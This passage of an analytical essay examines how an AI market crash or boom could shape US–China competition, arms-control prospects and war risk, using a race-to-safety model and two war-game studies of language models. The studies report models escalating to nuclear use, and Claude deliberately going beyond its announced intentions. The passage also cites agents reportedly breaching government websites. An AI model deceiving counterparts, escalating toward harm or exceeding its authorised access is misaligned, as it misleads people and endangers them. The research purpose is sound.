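So military money would mainly save small AI companies and those that already make weapons. Bego takes a similar view of the present market, but thinks governments might take over some infrastructure spending if they came to see AI companies as "too big to fail" in the competition with China. A loss of faith in language models might put off military buyers as well as investors. Makers of drones and other specialised systems would suffer less, because they need few data centres.

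### Could a crash make an agreement easier?

During the boom, investors have paid for nearly all of the American lead in AI. After a crash, the US government would have to pay for more of the race with China, which might make it more willing to agree to limits.

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit their largest AI systems, and keeping the agreement is worth 100 to each. A government that secretly broke it would gain 150, minus what it spent on the extra development. If private investors paid most of the cost and the government paid 20, cheating would be worth 130, so the agreement would probably fail. If investors had left after a crash and the government had to pay 70, cheating would be worth only 80. The change would be smaller in China, where the state already pays for more than half of AI investment.

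Past cases give this idea limited support. The Soviet Union accepted a lopsided missile treaty when it could no longer afford to compete, but Russia showed little interest in new limits during its 2015 slump. A narrower American lead might also make an agreement easier to reach. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up and neither side had to accept permanent inferiority. But if China were still gaining, it might prefer to wait for better terms.

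Both sides would also need a way to check that the other was complying with any limits. Very large data centres are visible by satellite, and their power supplies are hard to hide. If a crash pushed developers towards small, efficient models, compliance would be much harder to verify. A government would also save little by giving up military AI that runs on cheap drones. A downturn therefore seems more likely to produce limits on the largest training projects than on the AI that armies use in battle.

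### If the boom continues

A continued boom would give both governments a larger economy to tax and better AI to buy. It would also give the United States an enormous civilian reserve of compute that it could take over in a war. The effect on the armed forces would be delayed. If Scharre is right that the AI the US military uses is at least five years behind the best available, it will not have the equivalent of 2026's models until 2031 or later, unless it learns to adopt new systems faster.

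During a continued boom, fear could grow sooner than military strength. If Chinese leaders believed forecasts that AI may surpass top experts before 2028, and expected the United States to get there first, they might think they had only a year or two to prevent a permanent disadvantage. They could respond by spending more, stealing American models, sabotaging data centres or, in the worst case, starting a war while they still had a chance of winning. American leaders might feel the same pressure if China began to catch up. Boehmer's finding that economic growth makes violent conflict between states more likely is another reason not to assume that a boom is safe.

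But a boom also gives both countries more to lose from a war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there would halt the American data-centre boom and badly damage China's trade. Export controls weaken this deterrent, because China has less reason to protect a supply of chips it isn't allowed to buy.

### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

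Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth *s* − Δ to the follower, which is its chance of success. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by the value of that success to the follower. The follower stays behind if:

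*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing, which is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also give the average danger before anyone knows how large the lead will be. Each table row after the first changes one thing from the first row.

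| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity falls to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *μ* rises to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Raising *μ* makes skill more important relative to risk-taking. When *μ* is 1, the most a team can gain from skill equals what it can gain by abandoning all precautions. Cutting safety is less tempting when *μ* is 2, because the team can then gain twice as much from skill.

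The surprising result is that the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety precautions to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. A team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, has less to gain from taking risks.

### What a crash would change in the model

Money does not appear in the model, so a crash matters only through its effect on the quantities that do. The clearest danger is that a crash could narrow the American lead. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 37.5%. If a crash cut the lead to 0.2, the chance would rise to 75%, and enmity would have to fall to 0.32 to bring it back to 37.5%.

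However, the winner's safety depends partly on its lead over the second-place team, and at present the top two teams are both American labs. Suppose two American labs have capabilities of 1 and 0.95, and a Chinese lab has 0.6. The lead is then 0.05, and with an enmity of 0.8 the winner's safety is only about 6%. If a crash forced the American labs to merge, the lead would be 0.4 and safety would rise to 50%. The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, though two American companies probably fear each other's success less than they fear China's. A crash could thus make the race safer by reducing the number of labs near the front, even if it helped China catch up a little. It could also make the race more dangerous if cheap open models brought in more countries.

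Enmity might rise if each country blamed the other for its troubles, or if China came to see rescued American labs as part of the US armed forces. It might fall if both governments became more interested in saving money. A shortage of compute has mixed effects on *μ*. It makes skill more important, because researchers who can do more with less have an advantage. But it also gives labs more to gain from skipping safety tests, because doing so frees chips they badly need.

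Labs that depend on military contracts would probably publish less. In the model, less knowledge usually means less danger, but the teams in it judge the odds correctly. Real governments often assume the worst about what they can't see. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own forces before satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

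The percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations, not as forecasts. The model assumes one race with one winner, and that safety depends only on the winner's choices. If a country can copy a rival's AI within a year, it loses less by coming second and has less reason to take risks with safety.

### How AI could start or widen a war

AI could make a war between the United States and China more likely even if neither side ever built an AI powerful enough to cause a disaster by itself.

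One danger is that military AI could speed up a crisis. A missile fired from a submarine can reach its target in 10 to 15 minutes, and software that sorts radar and satellite data in seconds could give leaders more of that time to think. But if each side expects the other to use software to act within seconds, both may automate more steps, and a clash between drones could escalate before anyone senior knows about it.

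False alarms are another danger. If a warning system examines a million events a year and mistakes one in 100,000 for an attack, it will raise ten false alarms a year. If a real attack comes once a century, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every true one. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An officer who trusted an AI because it was nearly always right might find it harder to make that judgment.

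AI agents could also do something that looks like an attack. In 2026, OpenAI's agents reportedly breached US government websites, and Trump warned that companies could face penalties for this. If the agents had been Chinese, officials in Washington would have had to decide whether Beijing had ordered the breach.

The danger most closely tied to a boom is the fear that a rival will gain a lasting advantage. A country with nuclear weapons can deter an attack if some of its missiles would survive. If it has 20 hidden launchers and an enemy has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of losing all 20 is about one in a million. If better AI for analysing satellite images raised the enemy's chance against each launcher to 95%, the chance of losing all 20 would be 36%, and at 99% it would be 82%. A government that saw this coming might build many more missiles or plan to fire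 them early. Hiding places and decoys can improve too, so the enemy may never reach such figures, but the fear that it will could be enough to start an arms race.

### War games with language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave in a crisis by having them play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Three models played 21 games, with each model facing each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the other side couldn't tell that this was an accident.

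The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing badly.

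GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games and lost every game against other models. With one, it used them in every game and won 75% of its games against other models. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack near the end. A boom poses a similar danger if one country thinks it is about to lose for good. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

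The models also misread each other. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further once the crisis became nuclear. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, but Claude's private reasoning showed that it was deliberate.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger but simpler test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers varied by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences about the threat. Eight American and Chinese models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, choosing from a fixed list of options. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers. They recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

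GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so the contrast must come largely from differences between the tests. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns, which gave each model many chances to escalate. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 27% of such games. That is far below 64%, so something else must have contributed. Payne's games also had winners and losers, aggressive rivals and risk-taking leaders, and the models may have been playing to win.

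The models' advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same prompt agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases, and in 24% some answers recommended a nuclear option while others recommended a non-nuclear one. Overall, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of the gap between countries may reflect real differences in policy. When the researchers repeated some of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

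Jensen and colleagues also asked AI models whether a country should cooperate with arms-control agreements. The Chinese model GLM and Google's Gemini chose not to cooperate about 70% of the time, but the only choices were to cooperate or not. When the researchers added a third option to a sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions.

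Neither experiment included human players for comparison, and both tested models that their developers have since replaced. They also don't show how a president or general would use a model's advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model's advice can still influence those decisions, particularly if officials get one confident answer and don't ask the same question again.

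If a crash helped cheap Chinese models spread, more defence ministries might rely on them. In this test, the two models most likely to choose nuclear options, GLM and DeepSeek, were Chinese and gave the least consistent answers about escalation. But the model least likely to choose nuclear options, Baidu's ERNIE, was also Chinese, so a ministry could infer little from a model's country of origin and would have to test the model itself.
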